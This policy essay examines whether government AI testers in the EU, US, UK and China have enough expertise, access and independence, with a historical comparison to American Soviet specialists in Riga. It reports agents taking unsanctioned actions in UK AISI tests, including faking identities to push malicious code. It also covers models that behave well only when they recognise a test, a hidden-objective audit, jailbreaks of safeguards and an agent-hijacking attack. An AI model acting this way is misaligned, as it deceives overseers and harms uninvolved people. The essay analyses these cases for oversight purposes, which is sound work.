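### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had called for active enforcement, estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement. Some of the safety team may not be technical specialists. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, had 100 people in its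 technical team alone a year earlier.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people. The job would probably take more than 150, according to the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS), which also attributes slow recruitment to rigid EU pay scales.

EU staff rules fix pay by grade and have no equivalent of the technical allowance that makes up nearly half of UK AISI's top salaries. EU salaries are exempt from national income tax, but a lab can still offer far more. The staff rules also normally require EU citizenship, which excludes most of the British and American researchers who might otherwise apply. UK AISI has no comparable requirement for many technical jobs.

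The safety team also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole AI Office, ran it as well, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. His knowledge of the Commission may help him enforce the law, but he will depend on his staff to judge whether a lab's evidence is convincing.

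The AI Office looks outside for some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including tests for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same announcement introduced a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations. One informed whistleblower could tell a small team where to look, which might save it months of work.

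With this help, the safety team can probably read the companies' answers and evaluate a few models in depth, but it is unlikely to be able to thoroughly evaluate every major release. Touzet suggests concentrating on the few companies that build the most capable models. That seems sensible, because officials in Brussels can punish a misleading answer only if they notice that it is misleading.

### American bills and state audits

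No federal law requires an American lab to let the government test a model before release, and the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Most of the bills about CAISI would give it a firmer legal basis but would not make testing mandatory.

| Measure | Main provisions | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Establishes CAISI by law, with funding of up to $20 million | House Science Committee considered amendments in June 2026 |
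| Great American AI Act | $100 million for CAISI, and licensed auditors for frontier companies | Discussion draft, not introduced by July 2026 |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | Establishes CAISI by law, with no new enforcement powers | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 and referred to committee |
| Illinois audit law | Annual independent audits | Audits begin in 2028 |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise only $20 million because a procedural rule bars bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, Transformer reported. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. Some in Congress have considered moving it to another department because the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth, may conflict with safety testing.

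The draft Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST, but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier companies. Each company would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The government would decide who is qualified to inspect a lab without having to employ the inspectors. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's two drafters, has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Most Democrats objected to how broadly the draft would override state AI laws, which left it with little chance of passing in this Congress.

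The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, relies on voluntary cooperation. CAISI would assess AI systems using public information and whatever companies chose to provide. Only CAISI and the company could see material that the company considered confidential, and other agencies could get only aggregated, anonymous information. These limits might make labs more open with CAISI, but they could also stop it from giving the NSA or CISA the details of a dangerous flaw it had found in a particular model.

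A few bills would make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of some AI models before deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another bill in September 2025 that would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part before releasing a system, or pay at least $1 million a day.

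Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk. The next Congress may therefore be more interested in compulsory testing, but President Trump could veto a bill that requires it.

Illinois has gone further than Congress by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require an outside audit. Audits could give a state useful information even if it lacks a large technical staff. However, an annual audit may miss models that a lab trains and uses between audits, and the state still needs someone who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one. A federal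 law that overrides state rules could also end the Illinois requirement before the first audit.

### The British debate

British ministers have considered compulsory testing for years. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the technology secretary at the time wanted to put the labs' voluntary testing agreements into law. Testing was still voluntary when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026. He said that UK AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). As of August, the government had not committed to a compulsory system.

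In September the White House reportedly asked labs to withhold new models from UK AISI. The request weakened Narayan's defence of voluntary access, but a British law might not have solved the problem. Parliament can ban the sale of an untested model in Britain, but it would have much more trouble forcing an American company to hand over a model that it doesn't yet sell there. A lab under pressure from both governments might have delayed its British launch. The law would still have given labs a commercial reason to resist the White House's request, because complying would have kept them out of the British market.

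A testing law would also have to define what counts as the model. eWeek points out that officials could test the base model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. UK AISI's tests in late July show why the difference matters. In 122 runs with the developers' cyber filters switched off and internet access available, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

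A test of the base model without internet access could not have produced that behaviour in the real world, but the government's own test reached people who had nothing to do with it. If this can happen to one of the most experienced public testing bodies, inspectors with a legal right to test but less practice could cause serious damage. Legal powers would make technical skill more important, because the state would be responsible for testing dangerous systems safely.

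### China's security assessments

China already makes testing a condition of release for many AI services. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most general chatbots. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering to the public, so they leave much the same gap for internal models as the EU's rules do.

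Under a 2024 technical standard, the company, or an assessor it hires, prepares at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content and other risks, then asks the model at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. This limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. Officials review the results and can ask the model questions of their own.

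This testing requires people who know what the Chinese state forbids, which is a different skill from testing whether an agent can break into a network. Little is publicly known about the testers' qualifications. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a team from the regulator had tested the company's model in its conference room. The model failed the first time for reasons that were unclear to the company, so its staff asked other companies what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

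China does have researchers who can test for more dangerous abilities. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of whether leading models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks or copy themselves without permission. It is unclear whether the regulator uses such evaluations when deciding whether to approve a model.

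## Can deep training make up for limited contact?

A government's experts will know a lab less well than the lab's own staff do, whether the government hires them, borrows them or backs them with legal powers. If good training can make up for that, governments should spend their money on training experts; otherwise, they should concentrate on getting better access. The American State Department faced a similar choice in the 1920s, when it needed to understand the Soviet Union but had no diplomats there.

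### The Riga listening post

The United States refused to recognise the Soviet government for 16 years after the Bolshevik Revolution. Britain and France recognised it in 1924, and most of Europe had followed by 1927, according to *Frenemy at the Gates* (Bellotti, 2024). American companies still traded with the Soviet Union, but the United States had no embassy in Moscow until after it recognised the government in 1933.

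Robert Kelley, who ran the department's Division of Eastern European Affairs, tried to make up for this with training. He recruited a small group of diplomats and had them study Russian language, history and culture. *The Listening Post* (Keagle, 1992) describes how they worked from an office in Riga, in neighbouring Latvia. They read everything published in Russia that they could get, interviewed travellers and refugees, followed Western writing about the country, and exchanged information with friendly governments, especially the British and the Germans.

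George Kennan, the best known of the trainees, described the course in an interview in The Foreign Service Journal (2004). The department offered serving diplomats three years of postgraduate training in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or Russian. They first had to work in the region for about 18 months, partly so that the department could see whether they would take to drink. Kennan served in Estonia and Latvia, then studied at the University of Berlin from 1929 to 1931. He thought its courses on Russian and Soviet life and economics were the best in the world at the time. Kennan later said that Kelley wanted him to have the education of a cultured pre-revolutionary Russian, and told him to put off purely Soviet subjects. Kennan then reported on the Soviet economy from Riga until 1933, according to The Foreign Service Journal, so he had spent about five years on Russia before he first worked in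 Moscow.

Other specialists trained differently. Charles Bohlen joined the Foreign Service in 1929 and, as one of the six most promising entrants, was soon learning Russian in Paris, according to Blumenthal's *Charles Bohlen*. Loy Henderson learned more on the job. He worked in Riga from 1927 to 1930, but did the political reporting he wanted only in the second half of his posting, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2008). He then spent three years under Kelley in Washington. The programme seems to have produced fewer than ten Russian specialists before the Second World War.

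### What the specialists got right and wrong

Keagle studied the Riga reports on living conditions, the Soviet power structure, the first Five-Year Plan and the collectivisation of farming, and concluded that they compare very favourably with the work of modern scholars. Distance mattered least on these subjects, because Soviet newspapers printed production figures and attacked officials who missed their targets, and refugees could describe what had happened in their villages. Someone who knew the language and the country could check the newspapers against the refugees' accounts. The reports had less influence than they deserved, which Keagle blames on the rigid ideology of the Hoover administration.

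The Moscow show trials are the best evidence for the value of training. Between 1936 and 1938, Stalin had former Bolshevik leaders tried for treason, and most of them confessed in public to elaborate plots. A Russian-speaking American diplomat attended each of the three trials: Henderson in 1936, Kennan in 1937 and Bohlen in 1938, according to Welch and Evans. The ambassador, Joseph Davies, a Democratic politician with no background in Russian affairs, attended the second and third, with Kennan interpreting for him in 1937. Davies largely believed the charges, while Henderson and Kennan could tell they were false.

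The two men differed in more than training. Kennan had also spent several years in Moscow by then, and Davies was there to improve relations with Stalin's government. But close contact also misled some American newspaper correspondents, who lived in Moscow for years and formed an idealised view of Stalin's modernisation of the country.

On other questions, contact mattered more. The Nazi–Soviet pact of August 1939 had secret terms that nobody could have learned by reading Soviet newspapers in Riga. A German diplomat in Moscow who opposed Hitler told Bohlen about them the day after the two governments signed the pact.

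The specialists' views on what Soviet leaders intended are the most disputed part of their record. In his 1977 book *Shattered Peace*, the historian Daniel Yergin argued that Kennan, Bohlen, Henderson and their colleagues shared what he called the "Riga axioms", the beliefs that Soviet foreign policy followed directly from communist ideology and that the West could never successfully coexist with such a state. According to a review in VQR, an American literary journal, Yergin assumed that Stalin in 1945 mainly wanted to consolidate his hold on Eastern Europe and was no immediate threat to the West. If that is right, the specialists misjudged the most important question they faced.

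But they were right about some of the consequences. Bohlen warned Roosevelt that his approach to Stalin would lead to either a serious quarrel between Britain and the Soviet Union or the division of Europe into spheres of influence. Europe then stayed divided for more than 40 years. The reviewer, writing before the Soviet archives opened, also pointed out that historians knew much more about American attitudes than about Soviet fears and intentions.

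It is also unclear how much distance had to do with the Riga axioms. *Imagining the Enemy*, a thesis on Kennan and Secretary of State James Byrnes, argues that Yergin's theory is too simple to explain such officials' motives. Kennan had lived in Moscow for more than five years in total by February 1946, when he sent the long telegram that shaped American policy. He had seen much of Stalin's terror firsthand, so his distrust can't have come only from studying the country from abroad. Kelley may have influenced his trainees too, since according to Bellotti he taught them to distrust the Soviet government.

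In 1949, Bohlen wrote that he thought everyone working on Soviet relations agreed that the tension came from the nature of the Soviet state. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several of the most senior specialists had learned from Kelley and worked from the same files. AI institutes could have a similar problem if most of their researchers come from two or three labs.

Academic specialists still wanted contact with the country they studied. Engerman writes in *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy* that Mosely, a leading American scholar of the Soviet Union, proposed scholarly exchanges to the Soviet foreign ministry in 1943. Regular exchanges began only in 1958. By the 1960s, students and younger academics resented the State Department's involvement and how closely the American organisers supervised their personal lives.

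### How far the comparison holds

An AI evaluator with no special access works much as the diplomats in Riga did, by reading what the labs publish, talking to people who have left, and comparing notes with allied governments. Former employees, like refugees, may be unusually critical of the place they left, and their knowledge stops on the day they left.

Evaluators have a great advantage over Kennan because they can repeat a test, whereas he couldn't rerun the Five-Year Plan with better weather to see whether the harvest improved. An evaluator can give a model the same task 100 times, change one sentence in the instructions, and run it another 100 times. Evaluators need much less background knowledge to predict what a model will do when they can try it. But they can't test models they don't have access to, and testing a model doesn't help them find out what a company's managers are planning.

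Governments can also hire former lab employees. Jade Leung came to UK AISI from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, whereas Kelley had little chance of recruiting from the Soviet foreign ministry. For such staff, deep training and contact partly overlap, at least for their first year or two in government.

Training in AI can go out of date much faster than Kennan's training did. The Russian he learned in 1929 was just as useful in 1946. A student who began a three-year course when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have finished in March 2026, when GPT-4 was several generations out of date. Statistics, biology and experimental design stay useful for longer, so they are safer subjects for a long course than the behavior of a particular model.

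### What tests at different access levels have found

The British and American institutes have tested many models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that UK AISI assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025. The governments have published detailed results for only some of their tests, so it is hard to say exactly what each extra degree of access has added.

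The joint tests of late 2024 took place before release, over a limited period. The American institute gave OpenAI's o1 a set of 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 18 (45%), while the best earlier model the institute had tested solved 14 (35%). Four challenges is a small difference on which to base a claim about national security. The institutes also bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American institute routinely did so using jailbreaks (tricks for defeating safeguards) that were already public.

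Evaluators can get results like these by sending queries to a model. The hacking scores show that o1 could do at least this much, but a team with better tools or more time might have got it to do more. Hurel and colleagues list other weaknesses of testing by queries alone. Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice of inputs may bias the result. They may also misunderstand why the model gave an answer, because they know little about its design.

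In 2025, the labs gave the institutes more access for some of the work on safeguards. OpenAI let UK AISI use versions of its models that would not refuse harmful requests, and see the reasoning of the systems that monitored its models. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of the filters that protect its models. The institutes found a method of defeating the filters that led Anthropic to redesign part of the system. Testers who can't see why a filter blocked a question have to guess what to change in the next attempt.

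CAISI's best-known finding that year depended more on skill. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and continued to study it after its release. Its staff found two security flaws that looked harmless alone. By combining them with a method of hijacking the agent, they took control of a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team that knew only language models, or only ordinary software security, would probably have missed this attack.

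The labs published most of these details themselves, and both had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation worked. But the accounts describe embarrassing flaws, which makes them more believable.

By 2026, CAISI frequently received models with their safeguards weakened or removed. NIST announced in May that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow tests in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which gives CAISI access to people who know about weapons or secret networks and whom a lab could not easily hire.

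In late July, UK AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters for its tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. With the filters on, it might have seen fewer and concluded that the models were better behaved than they were. But the institute apparently receives no information about how the leading models are trained, so it could describe this behaviour in detail but not explain where it came from.

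These examples suggest that more access produces better findings, but they don't prove it. The tests also differed in model, date, team and question, and a lab may give more access to the teams it already considers the best.

### What a short test can show

Short tests are especially weak at ruling out rare behaviour. If evaluators run a model ten times on a task in which it could break into a computer it has no permission to touch, and it never does, they still can't conclude that the model is safe.

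If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of one clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, provided the runs are independent. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the evaluators set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a model never breaks in during ten runs, the 95% upper limit on its break-in rate is about 26%. A model that broke in on a quarter of its attempts would still pass this test more than one time in 20. The limit falls to about 1% with 300 clean runs and about 0.1% with 3,000. For larger tests, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

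| Clean runs, no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Even a failure rate of 0.1% may not be reassuring. If people used the model for a million such tasks a day, it would fail at 1,000 of them.

UK AISI's July tests show how easily a short test can miss unsanctioned actions. If each of the 19 unsanctioned actions happened in a different run, about 16% of the runs contained one. An evaluator who did only ten runs would then have had nearly a one in five chance of seeing none.

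The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating one prompt 300 times shows evaluators a lot about that prompt but little about other situations, and running each of ten tasks 30 times still covers only ten situations. Evaluators' conclusions also depend on their statistical assumptions, and NIST guidance encourages them to state which statistical model they are using. A well-trained evaluator can get all of this right without the lab's help.

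A model that recognises tests is harder to assess. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does in 90% of runs. Only about 30 of the 300 clean runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise the test, so the highest failure rate compatible with the results is back to about 10%. If it recognises every test, clean runs set no limit on the failure rate, however many there are.

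Evaluators usually don't know how often a model recognises a test. If they can read its chain of thought, they can exclude the runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, but not those in which it noticed and didn't write it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived its testers, but in 2025 Apollo Research said it could not rule out that this was partly because the model knew they were testing it.

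Davies had a similar problem in Moscow, because the prosecutors had staged the trials for an audience. Kennan did better because he knew enough to notice what didn't fit. An experienced evaluator can design a test that looks more like ordinary work, but would still want something to compare the results with, such as records of how the model behaves when real customers use it, which only the lab can provide.

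### Full possession without contact: DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so American officials can study them without its permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. CAISI could run the model itself, but its report mentions no help from the people who built it.

CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. To make sure that a poor score would reflect a weak model and not a mistake in their own set-up, its staff repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same result as the company. With a closed model, they could have asked the lab's engineers to check the settings.

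NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compared the model with three American models on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
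| Fixing real software (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |

Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The model was close to its American rivals on the public science and software tests but much further behind on the two private problem sets.

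CAISI combined the benchmarks into one score using a method psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the gap between them determines how likely the model is to answer correctly. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

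The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare. This was an improvement on DeepSeek's earlier models, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found behind on cost as well as on performance and security.

Skilled outsiders who had the model's weights corrected a company's claims about its own product within weeks. This is strong evidence that training and possession of a model can make up for a lack of contact with the company, at least in judging how capable the model is.

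The evaluation could not show why the two sets of results differed. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have seen some of the public questions during training. DeepSeek has not published the training records that would help settle this. CAISI's findings also do not cover what the company is building next. The eight-month gap is between the best models each country has released, so the gap between their unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

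Even capability measurements depend on the evaluators' choices. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers on the public software benchmark. It thinks this is because of differences in the instructions, the tools and the amount of text it lets a model use. A lab's engineers would know which set-up gets the best results from their own model, but an outside team has to find it by trial and error and may stop too early.

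### The labs' reasons for limiting access

The DeepSeek evaluation was possible because the company publishes its model weights. Most leading American labs don't, and Hurel and colleagues examine their security reasons. Their paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, draws on three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts in total, some of them from labs. Google supported the project. The paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models. It excludes government regulators, though a public institute would raise many of the same concerns.

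Labs most fear theft of their models' weights. If an evaluator has full access, an attacker who breaks into the evaluator's computer could copy them. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have distilled its models through ordinary customer access.

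Labs also worry that outsiders could learn how they train their models, and that someone with permission to change a model could hide a backdoor in it. More mundane risks include an evaluator losing a password or a lab forgetting to cancel an account when the work is over. Hurel and colleagues rate each combination of access and risk in a matrix, part of which is shown here.

| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Defeating its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
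|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Model internals, to read | High | – | Medium | High |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

According to the paper, permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. Queries and evaluation results are among the least dangerous, but every kind carries some risk.

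A "high" rating in this matrix means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that harm is likely. The authors describe the ratings as indicative and say that they could change with the context. The ratings also don't compare evaluators with other users. Queries are rated "high" for defeating safeguards, for example, but every customer can send them, so letting 20 evaluators do so adds almost no risk. Giving evaluators the weights adds much more risk, because very few people outside the lab ever hold them.

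Few public examples exist of evaluators causing this kind of harm. The closest in the paper is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Most of the other examples involve hackers, an employee accused of stealing secrets, or a careless contractor. They show that such leaks happen, but not that evaluators are an especially common source.

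The proposed remedies would let labs reduce the risk without refusing access. Evaluators could study weights in a secure computing environment that prevents them from taking a copy. Labs could set passwords to expire automatically, screen the evaluators' staff, and limit each team to the parts of the model that its test requires. CAISI already has a research agreement with OpenMined, whose tools are meant for this kind of work.

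Some of these measures create problems for the evaluator. The paper recommends that labs and evaluators log and review each session. If the lab can read those logs, it may learn what the government is looking for and could train its next model to pass. A public institute with its own secure computers could avoid this by running the model itself, but then the lab would have to trust the institute with the weights. The security argument is therefore strongest against giving weights to a small non-profit with ordinary office security, and weaker against giving them to a government body that already protects military secrets. It is weaker still as a reason to withhold a list of the topics that a lab left out of its training data.

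### How to settle the question

The best test of how much access matters would be to give several equally skilled teams different levels of access to the same model and compare what they find. The organisers would need to plant a flaw in the model themselves so that they could tell what the teams had missed.

In a small 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. This result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it depends on a single team, which may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

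A larger version should also vary the teams' skill, with some made up of experienced evaluators and others of good engineers with only a few weeks' training. The organisers would assign access levels at random and give every team the same time and computing power. If the experienced teams found most of the flaws through queries alone, governments would have a good reason to put training first. If newly trained teams with the weights and training records did better than experienced teams without them, access should come first. Skill and access may also depend on each other, with the records helping only teams that already know what to look for.

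CAISI or UK AISI could run this experiment without any lab's permission. They could train several versions of an open-weight model with different hidden flaws, and show the complete training records to only some teams. The experiment could not measure the value of talking to the engineers who built a leading model. For that, a lab would have to let two government teams test the same unreleased model and allow only one of them to speak to its staff.

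## Can the experts stay independent of the labs and of politicians?

Evaluators learn more when a lab gives them access, but the lab can then influence them by threatening to withdraw it. The lab may also supply some of their computing power and hire them a few years later. Economists call an overseer "captured" when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee.

Experts who work for the state also answer to politicians. A president or minister can dismiss their director, cut their budget or hold back their reports. The experts may feel pressure to call a model safe because the government wants growth, or dangerous because the government has quarrelled with the company that made it.

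Protecting experts from one kind of pressure can expose them to the other. An institute that takes nothing from the labs depends entirely on the politicians who set its budget. If it accepts free computing from the labs, it can survive a budget cut more easily, but it then has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A rule that stops a president from removing an honest director also protects a director who has become too close to a lab.

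CAISI ran into this problem in June 2026, when the White House restricted its public work. OpenAI was one of its strongest defenders, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The company talked to officials about preserving the centre's power and publicly called for it to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI may well have been right, but a testing centre that needs political help from a company it tests has a reason to avoid quarrelling with it.

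### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He had published research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

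Burns started on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, gives two reasons, both from unnamed sources. Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior White House officials had not heard about his selection in advance. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

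The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Someone who starts on a Monday may still be onboarding on Thursday, so the two accounts are compatible on that point, but they differ on who made the decision. The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal both reported that it came from the White House, which makes that version more likely.

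There is a reasonable case against putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of CAISI. The centre tests competing companies' models and negotiates with those companies for access. Burns sold his shares, which ended his most direct financial interest, but he would still have had friends at Anthropic and perhaps a chance of going back. OpenAI or xAI might have hesitated to show him an unreleased model. Some conservatives also had suspicions about Anthropic's influence already. Three days before Burns started, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that an adviser to President Biden had hired staff who went on to support policies Anthropic favoured. The adviser and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor.

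Federal ethics rules already cover many of these conflicts of interest. Officials may not work on matters that affect their own finances. For a year after changing jobs, they should normally stay out of specific matters involving their former employer, unless their agency authorises it. Burns could have run CAISI while a deputy handled Anthropic, but that would have been awkward in April 2026 because Anthropic had just built Mythos, the model the government most urgently needed to understand.

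Supporters of hiring from labs argue that few people outside them have the necessary experience of training a leading model or testing one throughout its development. The administration seems to have accepted this argument for other staff. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that summer, according to Transformer. The administration had also made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, its first AI czar. The objection to Burns therefore seems to have been mostly about Anthropic rather than industry ties in general.

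But a director doesn't have to be the best researcher on staff, because much of the job is winning money, negotiating with companies and explaining results to officials. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he probably knew more about those tasks than Burns did. He resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and NDTV reported that the administration did not disclose the reason.

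The Burns case will probably make recruiting harder. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the country had rewarded Burns "with a punch in the face". Burns had made the financial sacrifice that a strict conflict-of-interest policy would require and lost the job anyway, so other researchers with valuable shares in a lab have less reason to sell them for a government post.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

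In May 2026, the White House told CAISI to take down an announcement about its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In early June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The centre continued to test models and share its findings inside government.

The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing. The White House replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The halt may also have been innocent, since a civilian centre that publishes its own verdicts when a new classified test is about to define which models are dangerous could cause confusion or reveal a weakness that attackers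 might use. But the framework was final by the beginning of August, and the centre had still not resumed its reports in November.

The halt had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If the government publishes the flaws of Chinese models but withholds its findings on American ones, readers can't compare the two. One assessment is not enough to show that this was the policy, and the government may have thought people needed a warning about a model anyone could download.

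In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to justify the removal of Burns, the deleted announcement and the block on publishing. He also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, because it had reportedly left those results out of its latest evaluations. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to do this research and publish it "as appropriate", so Khanna could accuse the department of neglecting the president's instructions. His letter also claimed that the White House had forced Fall out, but the Commerce Department said Fall had resigned.

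Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published in November, mentions no reply. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, whose officials were by then also reporting informally to a White House office.

### Secrecy about tests in Britain

The British government says little about which models UK AISI can test. In January 2026, a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) refused to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could use. He cited commercial and security sensitivities and said the institute aimed to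 publish results where possible.

Labs have a legitimate interest in secrecy before a launch. If word got out that the institute had a new model, competitors would learn that it existed, and attackers could exploit any weakness disclosed before it was fixed. A company that trusts officials to keep quiet may hand over a model earlier or let them test it with fewer safeguards.

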